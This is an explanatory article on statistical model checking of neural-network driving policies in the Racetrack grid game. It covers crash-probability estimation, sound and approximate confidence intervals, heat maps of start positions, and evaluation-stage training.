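# Aggregation of failure probabilities in statistical model checking of learned control policies

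## Learned controllers and the Racetrack test problem

Statistical model checking of a learned control policy measures how often a trained controller fails. A program simulates the controller many times from a chosen start state, counts the runs that end in failure, and bounds the error of the resulting estimate. The controller is usually a neural network. Nobody can tell from its weights whether it is safe, so the tester treats it as a black box and observes how the system behaves under its control. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) gave this approach its name, usually shortened to DSMC.

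The method yields one failure probability for each start state, and even a small system has many start states. Reporting a single number, or a picture that fits on a page, requires combining most of these probabilities or leaving them out. The main test bed for this problem is Racetrack, a driving game on a grid. It is simple enough for a computer to work through every start position, but trained networks still crash.

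### From decision process to Markov chain

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a system in which a controller chooses actions whose outcomes are partly random. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on s and a, not on earlier states or actions.

An MDP has no failure probability without a policy, a rule π that picks an action π(s) in every state. For example, a careful driver and a reckless one can crash at very different rates on the same icy road. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has a fixed probability of moving to each possible successor. Each start state then has one definite crash probability, even if no one has computed it.

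In DSMC the trained network is the policy. *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, by Baier, Christakis and colleagues, explains that the network receives a description of the current state and returns the next action, and that the analysis needs nothing else from it. The resulting probability therefore depends on both the network and the model. For example, making the simulated road more slippery changes the crash probability even if the network's weights stay the same.

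### The rules of Racetrack

Racetrack began as a game played with a pen on squared paper, and AI researchers later adopted it as a benchmark for planning and learning. The track is a grid in which each cell is a wall, open road, or part of the start or goal line. The car's state consists of its position p = (x, y) and its velocity v = (vx, vy) in cells per step.

At each step the policy chooses an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 in each of the x and y directions, which gives nine possible actions. *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model*, by Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, specifies that the acceleration is added to the velocity before the car moves by the new velocity. In the noisy version, which models a slippery road, the acceleration sometimes has no effect and the car keeps its old velocity. The DSMC experiments set the probability of this at 20% unless they state otherwise.

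Suppose the car is at (3, 4) with velocity (1, 0), and the policy chooses acceleration (0, 1).

- With probability 0.8 the acceleration works. The velocity becomes (1, 1) and the car moves to (4, 5).
- With probability 0.2 it fails. The velocity stays (1, 0) and the car moves to (4, 4).

The car crashes if it leaves the grid or if its path crosses a wall cell, so a fast car cannot jump over a wall. The model checks the path by placing evenly spaced points on the straight line between the old and new positions and rounding each point to the nearest cell. The number of points equals the larger of the two speed components. A car that leaves (3, 4) with new velocity (3, 1) passes through (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 5), and a wall in any of these cells ends the run. The same check detects the goal line. If a path crosses both a wall and the goal line, the first one reached counts.

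Three maps from the older planning literature recur in the experiments. Barto-small and Barto-big are named after Andrew Barto, who co-wrote a 1995 article on learning to act that used Racetrack. Barto-big measures 30 by 33 cells. The third map, Ring, has two routes to the goal, one through the top and one through the bottom.

Racetrack is much simpler than driving a real car. It has no traffic or fuel consumption, and the policy receives its exact position and speed instead of a camera image. Baier and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications but defend the game as a test problem because researchers can add the missing features one at a time and, on small maps, compute the best achievable policy exactly. Even that policy can crash on a slippery enough road, so a learned policy's failure rate must be compared with it to determine how much of the failure is due to poor decisions rather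 than chance.

### Start configurations and crash probability

A start configuration is a start position together with a start velocity. A trace is the step-by-step record of one simulated run from a start configuration. *TraceVis*, the project page of a visualisation tool for Racetrack, defines it as a complete run, which ends when the car reaches the goal or crashes. One start configuration leads to many traces because each attempt by the policy to change the velocity can succeed or fail.

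The crash probability P(p, v) is the probability that a run from (p, v) ends in a crash. The step rule ties each value to two others. If a is the acceleration that the policy chooses at (p, v), then

P(p, v) = 0.8 · P(p + v + a, v + a) + 0.2 · P(p + v, v).

Where a move hits a wall, 1 takes the place of the corresponding P on the right; where it crosses the goal line first, 0 does. For the step worked above, the crash probability at (3, 4) with velocity (1, 0) is 0.8 times the value at (4, 5) with velocity (1, 1), plus 0.2 times the value at (4, 4) with velocity (1, 0). There is one such equation for every start configuration, and the crash probabilities are their smallest non-negative solution. (The word "smallest" is there for cars that stand still forever. Their equation reduces to P = P, which any number satisfies, and the right answer is 0.)

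Changing only the start velocity can change the crash probability from 0 to 1, even with the same start cell and policy. In a toy example, the car starts in a dead-end corridor one cell wide, with three free cells between it and the end wall, and the policy always brakes. At speed 3, the first successful braking step moves the car two cells, the second moves it one more, and the third stops it in the last cell before the wall. All three braking attempts must succeed, which happens with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the crash probability is 0.488. From the same cell, the equation gives a crash probability of 0.078 at speed 2 and 0.0016 at speed 1. A crash is certain at speed 4 and impossible at speed 0.

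Full-size maps also have starts from which a crash is inevitable. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of training Racetrack networks and tested them from various kinds of start. It left out one combination, starts on the start line with a random velocity, because more of those led to an inevitable crash than to a solvable race.

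### Crashing and reaching the goal

The DSMC experiments measure whether a run eventually crashes and whether it reaches the goal without crashing. The probabilities of these two outcomes add up to 1 if every run ends in one of them, but a run can also do neither. For example, the car at rest in the corridor has a crash probability of 0 and a goal probability of 0.

When the researchers raised the penalty for crashing during training, the networks learned to stay where they were or to drive in circles. Such a network would look perfect if only crash probabilities were reported. Goal probability is a stricter measure because both crashes and endless runs lower it, but it doesn't distinguish between them. If the goal probability is 0.6, the crash probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

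Simulated runs also need a step limit, because a run in which the car keeps circling would never end. The DSMC experiments stop a run after 10,000 steps. Gros, Höller and colleagues stop at 1,000 steps and count the unfinished runs as timeouts. Their noise level is 10%, half the usual DSMC setting, so their success rates do not apply directly to the DSMC maps.

### How the networks learn to drive

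The networks in the DSMC experiments come from deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error without examples from an expert. Each move earns a reward. Reaching the goal earns 100, a crash earns a negative amount that the researchers set between −50 and −20, and every other move earns 0. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, the sum of all rewards in a run with later ones counting for less:

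G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a goal reached later is worth less, and the network has a reason to hurry.

For a given state, the network estimates the expected return from taking each of the nine accelerations and following the policy afterwards. The policy picks the acceleration with the highest estimate. During training, the program plays many races and makes some moves at random, so that it tries moves the current policy would avoid. It compares each estimate with the reward that followed plus 0.99 times the highest estimate for the next state, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Its 15 inputs give the position, the velocity, the distance to the wall in eight directions and the distance to the goal.

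The reward values are a practical compromise that made training work, and were not chosen to express how bad a crash is compared with a slow lap. Harsher crash penalties produced cars that idled, and milder ones produced cars that learned to crash quickly. Gros, Höller and colleagues also tried a small penalty for every step, a more natural way to encourage speed, but training then converged very poorly.

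The choice of starting positions also affects training. In the standard DSMC set-up, each training episode starts at a random cell of the map with velocity zero. Starting only on the start line was slower and less robust, and in one training run the car did not reach the goal until about episode 17,000. Under either scheme, training covers high speeds only where the network's own driving produces them. The network may therefore have had little or no practice with a start configuration that puts the car in a bend at full speed.

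### Why a high return can hide crashes

Developers usually judge a network in training by its average return. Gros, Höller and colleagues, for instance, kept the weights with the best average over the last 100 episodes. A high average is weak evidence of safe driving, for two reasons.

The return depends on both crashes and time, so a faster policy can score higher even if it crashes more often. A cautious route that always reaches the goal on step 40 has a return of 100 · 0.99³⁹, or about 67.6. A fast route that reaches the goal on step 20 nine times out of ten and crashes otherwise averages 0.9 · 100 · 0.99¹⁹, or about 74.4, before crash penalties. Even the harshest penalty in use lowers that average by at most 5, to no less than 69.4. A network that learns to prefer the fast route is therefore correctly following its training objective, even though the cautious route never crashes.

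The other reason is that the average covers many different starts. The *Deep Statistical Model Checking* project page describes this as a general weakness of reinforcement learning, since an objective based on average reward may disregard rare but critical situations. A hundred episodes from random cells cover at most a hundred start cells, and a few bad ones among them barely change the mean. On Barto-big, between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average return rose slightly and goal probability improved over the map as a whole. In an area near the start of the track, however, goal probability fell below 0.25, and the learning curve did not show this drop.

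Scoring decisions one at a time does no better. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023), a paper on training networks to copy an expert planner, gives the example of a walker on a frozen lake with holes. A policy that agrees with the expert in every state but one has almost perfect accuracy, but it can still perform badly if its one wrong action leads into a hole. Gros, Höller and colleagues trained some networks on Racetrack to imitate optimal decisions and others by deep Q-learning. The networks that learned from a fixed set of expert examples chose the optimal acceleration more often than the Q-learning networks, but also crashed more. The researchers convincingly attribute this to the fastest line, which runs close to the walls, where a small mistake is fatal. The Q-learning networks took longer routes that avoided such places.

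How often a policy crashes has to be measured separately from each start configuration, and there are many of these. Barto-big has 990 cells. If half of them are open road and each velocity component runs from −3 to 3, there are about 24,000 start configurations, each with its own value of P(p, v). A heat map, which colours each cell of the track by a probability, can show only one of the cell's 49 values (one for each velocity) or some blend of them. A single safety figure can show only one value for the whole track. Whoever writes up the test has to choose which probabilities to show, which to combine, and by what rule.

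## Estimating the crash probability from one start state

DSMC estimates P(p, v) for one start configuration at a time, as the share of simulated runs from that configuration that end in a crash. A statistical rule relates the number of runs to the likely size of the error.

### One run, step by step

The DSMC experiments used modes, an existing statistical model checker to which the researchers added a connection to neural networks. Klauck (2022), in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*, describes the procedure. One run goes as follows:

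1. The program places the car at position p with velocity v.
2. It passes the current state to the network and takes the acceleration with the highest output.
3. It draws a random number to decide whether the acceleration takes effect.
4. It moves the car and checks the path for walls and for the goal line.
5. It goes back to step 2 until the car has crashed, reached the goal or made 10,000 steps.

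A run counts as 1 if the car crashed and as 0 otherwise. After n runs with k crashes, the estimate of the crash probability P is P̂ = k/n. The program holds only the current run in memory, and each call to the network takes between 1 and 4 milliseconds.

During these runs, the network's weights stay fixed and the program leaves out the random moves used in training. Figures recorded during training are a poor substitute for such runs. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues compared the average return during training with that in separate test runs, on Racetrack and other benchmarks. The training figure mostly lay outside the 95% confidence interval of the test figure. The network that looked best in training also performed well below the best one found in the test runs. The researchers attributed the gap to the random moves, the small samples behind each point of the training curve,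 and weights that keep changing during sampling.

### Runs that neither crash nor finish

A network can pick an action that the model does not allow in the current state. The DSMC researchers call such a state stalled. They add a state with no way out and send the run there, so it neither crashes nor reaches the goal. Taking the best-ranked allowed action instead would hide a defect that the test is meant to find.

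Like idling, stalling lowers the goal probability without adding to the crash count. On Racetrack, stalling should rarely happen, because the car can choose any of nine accelerations at each step and the network has nine outputs. Cars that idle or circle are more common there. On Barto-big, Klauck found many start cells in the first half of the track where the crash and goal probabilities sum to less than 1.

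The step limit can also make a network look safer than it is. P is the probability that the car ever crashes, but the test counts only crashes within 10,000 steps. Suppose a car keeps circling and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing at each step. It will crash eventually, so P = 1, but only about 9.5% of runs crash before the limit. A program could instead check whether a run has entered a loop that it can never leave. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that the program would then have to store the states it has visited, which can be every state in the model. The limit makes no difference for a car that reaches the goal or hits a wall within a few dozen steps.

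### How many runs are enough

In the dead-end corridor described earlier, a car that starts at speed 3 crashes with probability 0.488. A test with 1,000 runs will produce about 488 crashes, with a standard deviation of about 16. Roughly two thirds of such tests give an estimate between 0.472 and 0.504.

To control this error, the tester chooses the largest acceptable error, ε, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, κ. The DSMC experiments use ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05. If the estimate is 0.30, the tester reports that P lies between 0.29 and 0.31, using a method that gives a wrong interval in at most 5% of tests.

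The simplest way to find a sufficient n is a bound that the statistician Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959, also known as the Hoeffding bound. It limits the probability that the estimate is too high by ε or more:

Prob(P̂ − P ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

A short derivation starts from Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative random quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean. Let X be the outcome of one run, 0 or 1. Applied to an exponential function of the crash count, the inequality gives, for any t > 0,

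Prob(P̂ − P ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tnε) · (E[e^(t(X − P))])ⁿ.

The expectation on the right is at most e^(t²/8) for any quantity between 0 and 1, so the whole right-hand side is at most e^(−tnε + nt²/8). This bound is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

The same bound holds for estimates that are too low. If each of the two errors may have probability κ/2, then e^(−2nε²) must be at most κ/2, and solving for n gives

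n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, the required number of runs is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445. Halving ε to 0.005 for greater precision quadruples this to 73,778. With ε kept at 0.01, lowering κ to 0.01 for greater confidence raises the number from 18,445 only to 26,492.

The formula contains neither P nor the number of states in the model. A tester can therefore fix the number of runs in advance, and a model with a hundred million states needs no more runs than the corridor. However, the number has to be large enough for whichever value of P requires the most runs. With 18,445 runs and P = 0.01, about 95% of estimates fall within 0.0015 of the true value, almost seven times as precise as the tester asked for.

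### Approximate and sound intervals

The usual textbook method needs fewer runs. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent outcomes is approximately normally distributed, and gives the 95% interval

P̂ ± 1.96 · √(P̂(1 − P̂)/n).

This interval is narrow when P̂ is close to 0 or 1, but the approximation is poor in these cases. Suppose the true crash probability is 0.001 and the tester makes 1,000 runs. The probability of seeing no crash is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimate and the width of the interval are then both 0, so in more than a third of such tests, the tester would wrongly report a crash probability of exactly 0 with no margin of error.

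A method's coverage is the share of tests whose interval contains the true value. A method is sound if its coverage is at least the stated level for every possible P. Budde and colleagues show that the textbook interval reaches the stated level only on average over all P. With 50 runs and a stated level of 90%, its coverage falls short for many values of P. Refined versions, such as the Wilson interval, are also unsound. According to the same paper, many statistical model checkers use either unsound methods or the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary.

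The Clopper–Pearson interval is sound and more economical. Its upper end is the value of P at which k crashes or fewer would have probability κ/2, and its lower end is the value at which k crashes or more would have that probability. In terms of the beta distribution, the interval is

[B(κ/2; k, n − k + 1), B(1 − κ/2; k + 1, n − k)],

where B(q; α, β) is the value below which a beta-distributed quantity with parameters α and β falls with probability q. (For k = 0 the lower end is 0, and for k = n the upper end is 1.)

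A tester can also save runs by checking the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough. This is called the Chow–Robbins method when it uses the textbook interval. It is also unsound, because a lucky streak makes both the estimate and the interval too small, so the test stops early. If P = 0.05 and the first check comes after 50 runs, about 8% of tests have had no crash by then and stop with an estimate of 0. Even the Clopper–Pearson interval loses its guarantee under this stopping rule.

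The table compares the number of runs needed for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The Okamoto and Clopper–Pearson numbers are fixed in advance, and the Chow–Robbins numbers are typical stopping points.

| Method | P = 0.5 | P = 0.05 | P = 0.01 | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okamoto bound | 18,445 | 18,445 | 18,445 | yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | about 9,700 | about 9,700 | about 9,700 | yes |
| Chow–Robbins | about 9,600 | about 1,800 | about 400 | no |

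The tester can get some of the saving at small P without losing soundness by first using part of κ for a small batch that gives a rough interval for P. The worst value in that interval then determines the size of the main batch. If the first batch shows that P is below 0.1, roughly 4,000 further runs are enough.

The modes checker offers several methods, and the run counts partly indicate which kind was used. One of them, the Okamoto bound, would have required 18,445 runs for every start cell. Klauck instead plots run counts on a scale from under 512 to 16,384 or more, and in her study of larger maps the average per start cell was roughly 1,000 to 5,000. So modes adapted the number of runs to the outcomes. The top of the scale is well above the maximum of roughly 9,600 runs that Chow–Robbins needs, which suggests a more cautious rule, but the counts alone do not show whether that rule was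 sound.

Gros and colleagues found that Clopper–Pearson needed about twice as many runs as the textbook interval in their experiments. Their program uses the approximate methods by default, although they recommend the sound ones for safety-critical uses. For some quantities, such as a total reward with no known upper limit, no sound method exists. A crash probability lies between 0 and 1, so a sound interval is always available, and it seems worth the extra simulation time.

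### When no run crashes

A careful policy may not crash once in the whole test. If the crash probability is P, the probability of n runs without a crash is (1 − P)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of P at which this equals 0.05:

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05) = 2.996. After 1,000 runs without a crash, the tester can rule out crash probabilities above about 0.003 at this level. After 18,445 such runs, the limit is about 0.00016. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval divides κ between its two ends, so its upper limit is higher, about 3.7/n.

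The textbook interval reflects none of this remaining uncertainty. One of the agents that Gros and colleagues tested had to cross a grid with moving obstacles. Their program determined that 1,000 runs were enough to estimate its collision probability, and they report the interval, after rounding, as 0.0 to 0.0. A thousand runs without a collision would still be compatible with a collision probability of about 1 in 330. The agent also reached its goal in only 49% of runs and often stood still, so even a collision probability of 0 would have been weak evidence that it could navigate.

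The limit is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so ruling out rare failures takes many runs. To show that P is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million runs without a crash. At 40 steps per run and 1 millisecond per network call, this takes 33 hours of computing for a single start configuration. If one run crashes, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs 4.7 million runs in total.

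Measuring a rare failure takes even more runs than ruling it out. An error of 0.01 is useful when P is 0.3, but when P is 0.001 it gives a range from 0 to about 0.011. Estimating P to within 10% of its true value takes about 384,000 runs for P = 0.001 and 384 million for P = 0.000001. For such cases, the modes checker includes importance splitting, which copies runs that come close to failure, continues each copy separately and gives each a smaller weight, so that more of the computing time goes into simulating the rare event.

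### What the tests cost

The variance of the estimate is P(1 − P)/n. The numerator is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and 0.0196 at P = 0.02 or P = 0.98. For the same variance, a method that adapts the number of runs to the outcomes therefore needs about thirteen times as many runs for a start where half the runs crash as for one where 2% or 98% do.

Klauck observed this pattern when she tested networks saved at different points of their training. The time per start cell was low for barely trained networks, high for half-trained ones and low again for well-trained ones. Barely trained networks take little time for a second reason, because they crash after a few steps and so their runs are short.

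The same thing happens within one map. Klauck compared a good and a bad network on a version of Barto-big with nine times as many cells. Near the start line, the bad network crashed quickly and almost always, so testing it took much less time than testing the good one. A short test therefore does not indicate that a start state is safe. In the first bend, the bad network sometimes crashed and sometimes got through, and in places testing it took over ten times as long as testing the good network.

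A controller does not need more test runs just because it is a neural network. Klauck also tested a simple hand-written controller that brakes near walls and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. It needed more runs than the trained networks because it drove closer to the walls and its outcomes varied more.

To find out how the amount of computation depends on map size, the researchers divided each cell of Barto-big into up to 25 smaller ones. The largest version had nearly 150 million states. They lowered the noise from 20% to 10% to make the task easier on large maps, and trained five networks for each size. The number of runs per start cell hardly changed, as the formulas predict. The time per start cell grew about linearly with the scale of the map, mainly because the car needed more steps to reach the goal. Differences between networks of similar overall quality affected the number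 of runs more than map size did.

This result is encouraging for testing from one start state. Testing from all of them takes much longer, because the number of start cells grows with the square of the scale. On the largest map, fully testing one good network from every cell, at velocity zero only, could take several hundred hours. The study had used 114,129 processing hours by the time of Klauck's thesis and 158,377 by the end, or about 18 years of computing. Since the runs are independent, many processors can share the work.

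### Computing the probability exactly

Exact probabilistic model checking avoids sampling error by solving the equations that link each state's crash probability to those of the next states. The standard method is value iteration. The program first gives every crashed state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then repeatedly recalculates all values from the equations. After m rounds, a state's value is the probability of a crash within m steps, which approaches P from below as m grows. If the program picks the best action in each state instead of the network's action, it finds the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve.

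The result covers every start configuration, but the program needs the whole state space, which is not a problem for small maps. The equations for a fixed network require one network call per configuration, or about 24,000 calls on Barto-big with speeds up to 3, while a single DSMC estimate with 18,445 runs of 40 steps makes about 740,000 calls. COOL-MC, a tool that Gros and colleagues mention, applies exact model checking to trained agents in this way.

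The advantage disappears as the model grows. If a second car on Barto-big had the same 24,000 configurations, the two cars together would have 576 million, and three would have nearly 14 trillion, too many to store. A simulated run would only have to track the one or two extra cars. The case for DSMC therefore rests on problems larger than the Racetrack maps used to demonstrate it.

Exact model checking can also give inaccurate results. Programs usually stop value iteration when the values barely change between rounds, but small changes do not guarantee that the values are close to the solution. For the circling car with a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing at each step, the value rises by 0.00001 per round. A program that stops when changes fall below 0.0001 would stop at once and report a crash probability of almost 0, when the true value is 1. Klauck notes that large errors of this kind occur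 only in very specific cases. Newer methods avoid them by approaching the solution from above as well as from below.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The statistical guarantee applies only to the simulated car. If the simulator is wrong, more runs bring the estimate closer to the wrong value. In older Racetrack models, for example, the number of points checked for collisions along the car's path equaled its horizontal speed. A car that moved one cell across and three cells up was checked only at the end of its move, so it could pass through a wall on the way. A tester's estimate from such a model could be too low even after a million runs.

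The assumptions about noise matter just as much. Racetrack draws the noise independently at each step, but a real patch of ice would affect several steps in a row. In the corridor, the crash probability at speed 3 is 0.488 if the three braking attempts are independent. If all three succeeded or failed together, with the same 20% chance of failure, the crash probability would be 0.2.

The guarantee also covers only the start configuration that the tester chose. In the corridor, a million runs at speed 2 would not show that a crash is certain at speed 4. With thousands of separate estimates, some will miss by more than ε.

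## Maps of crash probability over start positions

A heat map colours each start cell by its estimated crash probability or goal probability. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues introduced these maps together with DSMC and used them to find faults that the training figures had not revealed.

### From single estimates to a map

To draw a heat map, the program places the car at rest in each cell that is neither wall nor goal, performs a complete DSMC analysis with ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, and colours the cell by the result. A run counts only towards the cell where it started, even if the car crashes elsewhere on the track.

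The start velocity is always zero, so one of the cell's 49 start configurations represents all of them. Testing all 49 velocities would take roughly 49 times as long, and zero is a sensible choice because races and training episodes both begin at rest.

Testing even one velocity per cell takes many runs. Meerkamp (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Refinement*, counted 233 start cells on Barto-small. With an acceptable error of 0.05, the Okamoto bound requires 738 runs per cell, or 171,954 for the whole map, which took about 30 seconds on a machine with 12 processor cores. An acceptable error of 0.01 would require 25 times as many runs.

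The maps of goal probability use eight colours, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.998. The bands are narrow near 1, so a reader can tell a cell where 1 run in 200 fails from one where 1 run in 50 fails. All values up to 0.25 have the same colour. The top bands are narrower than the error that the test allows, so a cell with a true value of 0.992 can get the colour for values above 0.998.

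With κ = 0.05, about 12 of the 233 estimates on Barto-small could be off by more than 0.01. One cell slightly darker than its neighbours is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but a dark patch is much stronger evidence, because the program simulates each cell separately and chance errors rarely darken several adjacent cells together.

### Crash probabilities on the three maps

For each of the three standard maps, the researchers tested the network with the highest return, at 20% noise. On Barto-small, the crash probability was below 0.1 in most cells. On Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 on large parts of the track.

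Crash probability generally rose with distance from the goal. A longer drive has more bends and more steps at which an acceleration can fail. On Barto-small, however, crash probabilities were relatively high at a left turn shortly before the goal.

The colour of a cell shows the crash risk over the whole drive that starts there, and most of that risk may lie far ahead. If a network crashes half the time in one bend and drives perfectly everywhere else, every cell from which the car must pass through that bend has a crash probability of about 0.5. A large dark area can therefore come from a single fault, which may lie at the edge of the area.

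### Unavoidable risk and bad decisions

To find out how much of the risk in a dark cell comes from the network, the researchers compared the network with the best possible policy on Barto-big. They also made the comparison a stress test by having accelerations fail half the time, whereas the network had trained with 20% noise.

One map shows the network's goal probability at 20% noise, and a second shows the same network at 50%. A third, computed by exact model checking, shows the highest goal probability that any policy can achieve at 50% noise. At that noise level, the network matched the best policy only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere. Even the best policy was not certain to reach the goal.

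If G is the network's goal probability from a cell and G* is the best achievable one, the probability of not reaching the goal splits into two parts:

1 − G = (1 − G*) + (G* − G).

The network's failure probability, 1 − G, is the sum of 1 − G*, which is unavoidable, and G* − G, which comes from the network's decisions. For example, if G* is 0.95 and G is 0.60, the network fails with probability 0.40, of which 0.05 is unavoidable and 0.35 comes from its decisions.

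Meerkamp built a map on which the unavoidable part of the crash probability is large. It contains a narrow zigzag alley where the car must stop after each move to change direction. To get out from the middle of the alley, the car must brake to a standstill five times, and a failed braking attempt ends in the wall. With 10% noise, the best achievable goal probability from there is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so even a perfect driver's heat map would have a dark patch in the alley.

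Little of the crash probability on Barto-big and Ring is unavoidable. Meerkamp found that, even with 50% noise, the best achievable probability of reaching the goal, averaged over all start cells, was 98.9% on Barto-big and 98.2% on Ring. The best policy does at least as well with 20% noise, because it can imitate the higher noise level by sometimes choosing not to accelerate. With averages this high, fewer than 4% of the cells can have an unavoidable failure probability above 0.5. The crash probabilities above 0.5 on large parts of both maps were therefore mostly due to the networks.

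Poor learning is only one cause of the gap G* − G. The best policy in this comparison maximises the probability of reaching the goal and ignores time. As Meerkamp points out, such a policy gains nothing by driving faster than one cell per step. The network's reward favours early arrival, so even a network that had learned its task perfectly would take some avoidable risks.

The stress test also put the network on a more slippery road than it had trained on. Networks that Meerkamp trained with 50% noise had an average goal probability of 95.8% on Barto-big, about three percentage points below the best achievable value. His training differed in other details too, but the result suggests that retraining on a more slippery road would recover most of the lost performance.

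### Two faults that the learning curve hid

Heat maps revealed two faults that did not show in the learning curve, the plot of average return against the number of training episodes.

In the Barto-big example described in the first section, the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25 between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes. Average return peaked at 90,000 episodes, so a developer who selects networks by return would have chosen the version with the weak area.

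The return could rise despite this partly because discounting makes failures on runs that start far from the goal lower it less. Reaching the goal on step 5 adds 96.1 to the return, while reaching it on step 40 adds only 67.6. A network that gets a little faster near the goal can therefore make up for failed runs from distant starts.

Neither version is better for every purpose, but the 70,000-episode network is probably safer for a car that has to drive the whole track. Its advantage may be short-lived. Meerkamp analysed one network four times at intervals of 1,000 episodes and found that the goal probability of individual cells could change quickly. Two maps 20,000 episodes apart do not show when the weak area appeared, or whether another 1,000 episodes would have removed it.

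The other fault appeared on Ring, the map with two routes to the goal. The heat map of a network trained only from the start line showed that the network had not learned to drive the top part at all.

During that network's training, the car happened to reach the goal by the bottom route first. From then on, the network's estimates included the goal reward only for moves along the bottom route. The policy picks the move with the highest estimate, so almost every later episode also took that route. Only a long series of lucky random moves could have taken the car to the goal through the top.

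The learning curve could not show this because it averaged only over runs from the start line. Comparing it with the curve for random starts would not have helped, because random starts are often close to the goal. Discounting therefore reduces their returns less, and their curve is higher even if the driver is equally good from both kinds of start.

Whether the untrained top route matters depends on how the car will be used. If every race begins on the start line and the car always takes the bottom route, the top route is not needed. Meerkamp considers the same objection for a blind alley on one of his maps and replies that he wants a network that can drive from anywhere. Random starts did not completely remove the imbalance on Ring, where his networks still did slightly better in the lower half because they took that route more often and so had more practice on it.

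### Evaluation stages

An engineer who sees a weak area on a heat map can start more training episodes there. Evaluation stages do this automatically. Meerkamp tested an early form in his thesis, and a first paper followed in 2021. Gros, Groß and colleagues extended it in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023). On Racetrack, their method works as follows:

1. The program trains the network in the usual way for 10,000 episodes.
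2. It interrupts the training and uses DSMC to give each free cell a score E between 0 and 1 for a car that starts there at rest, where 1 is best.
3. It gives cells with low scores more weight in training.
4. It trains the network for another 10,000 episodes and goes back to step 2.

After ten evaluation stages, the network has trained for 110,000 episodes. The comparison networks also train for 110,000 episodes, but without evaluation stages.

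The weight of a cell i is w(i) = 1 − E(i) + 0.2, and the program can use it in two ways. In the variant called EID (evaluation-based initial distribution), it determines where episodes start. If all cells were equally likely before, the probability of starting in cell i becomes

p(i) = w(i) / Σⱼ w(j).

A cell with a score of 0.3 has weight 0.9, and a cell with a score of 0.9 has weight 0.3. The weaker cell therefore gets three times as many starts. Without the added 0.2, it would get seven times as many, and a cell with a perfect score would get none. The 2021 version did not have this constant, which the researchers added because it made training more stable and kept the network from forgetting what it had learned.

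The other variant, EPR (evaluation-based prioritized replay), leaves the start cells random and changes which past moves the network trains on most often. Deep Q-learning stores moves from past episodes in a replay buffer and repeatedly trains the network on a random sample of them. EPR draws each stored move with a probability proportional to w(i)^α, where i is the cell in which the move's episode started and α sets how strongly w(i) affects the draw. The network therefore trains more often on moves from episodes that started in weak cells.

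Both variants can use as their score either the expected return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 (EID^R and EPR^R), or the goal probability (EID^G and EPR^G). The goal probability is closer to what a safety tester wants to know.

Meerkamp tried the simpler approach of training directly for goal probability, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for everything else and no discounting. The network learned to drive reasonably well, then lost the skill within a few thousand episodes and did not recover. Without discounting, neighbouring cells have almost the same value, so a small error in the network's estimates can make it choose the wrong move. In one test, a car one cell from the goal drove away from it.

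EPR^G avoids this problem because it keeps the original reward and uses the goal probability only to choose which episodes to replay. It trains the network more on episodes from weak cells, but the unchanged reward still favours a fast, risky route over a slow, safe one if the fast route has the higher return.

### How much evaluation stages helped

Meerkamp's thesis gives the most detailed numbers. He compared standard training with weighted starts, which correspond to EID^G, and with a combination of weighted starts and weighted replay. He updated the weights every 1,000 episodes and trained each type of network ten times from the same partly trained network. From each training run he kept the version with the best average goal probability and retested it with 26,492 runs per cell.

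The table gives his average goal probabilities, in percent, for the regions he had marked on each map as hard or especially interesting.

| Map | Noise | Best achievable | Standard training | Weighted starts | Weighted starts and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-big | 50% | 97.1 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Ring | 50% | 96.5 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Narrow alley | 10% | 79.8 | 32.9 | 74.1 | 75.4 |
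| River | 50% | 89.2 | 46.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Maze | 10% | 96.0 | 59.8 | 86.5 | 84.8 |

On Maze, weighted starts closed about three quarters of the gap between standard training and the best achievable value. The combined method closed about a third of the gap on River and about an eighth on Barto-big. Cells near the goal became slightly worse on Barto-big and River, probably because fewer episodes started there.

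Meerkamp designed the Narrow alley, River and Maze tracks after an early test on Barto-small showed almost no benefit from weighted starts. The average goal probability was 92.7% with standard training and 92.8% with weighted starts. The cells on Barto-small are too similar for extra practice in some of them to matter, so the method seems to help mainly on tracks with a few places that are much harder than the rest.

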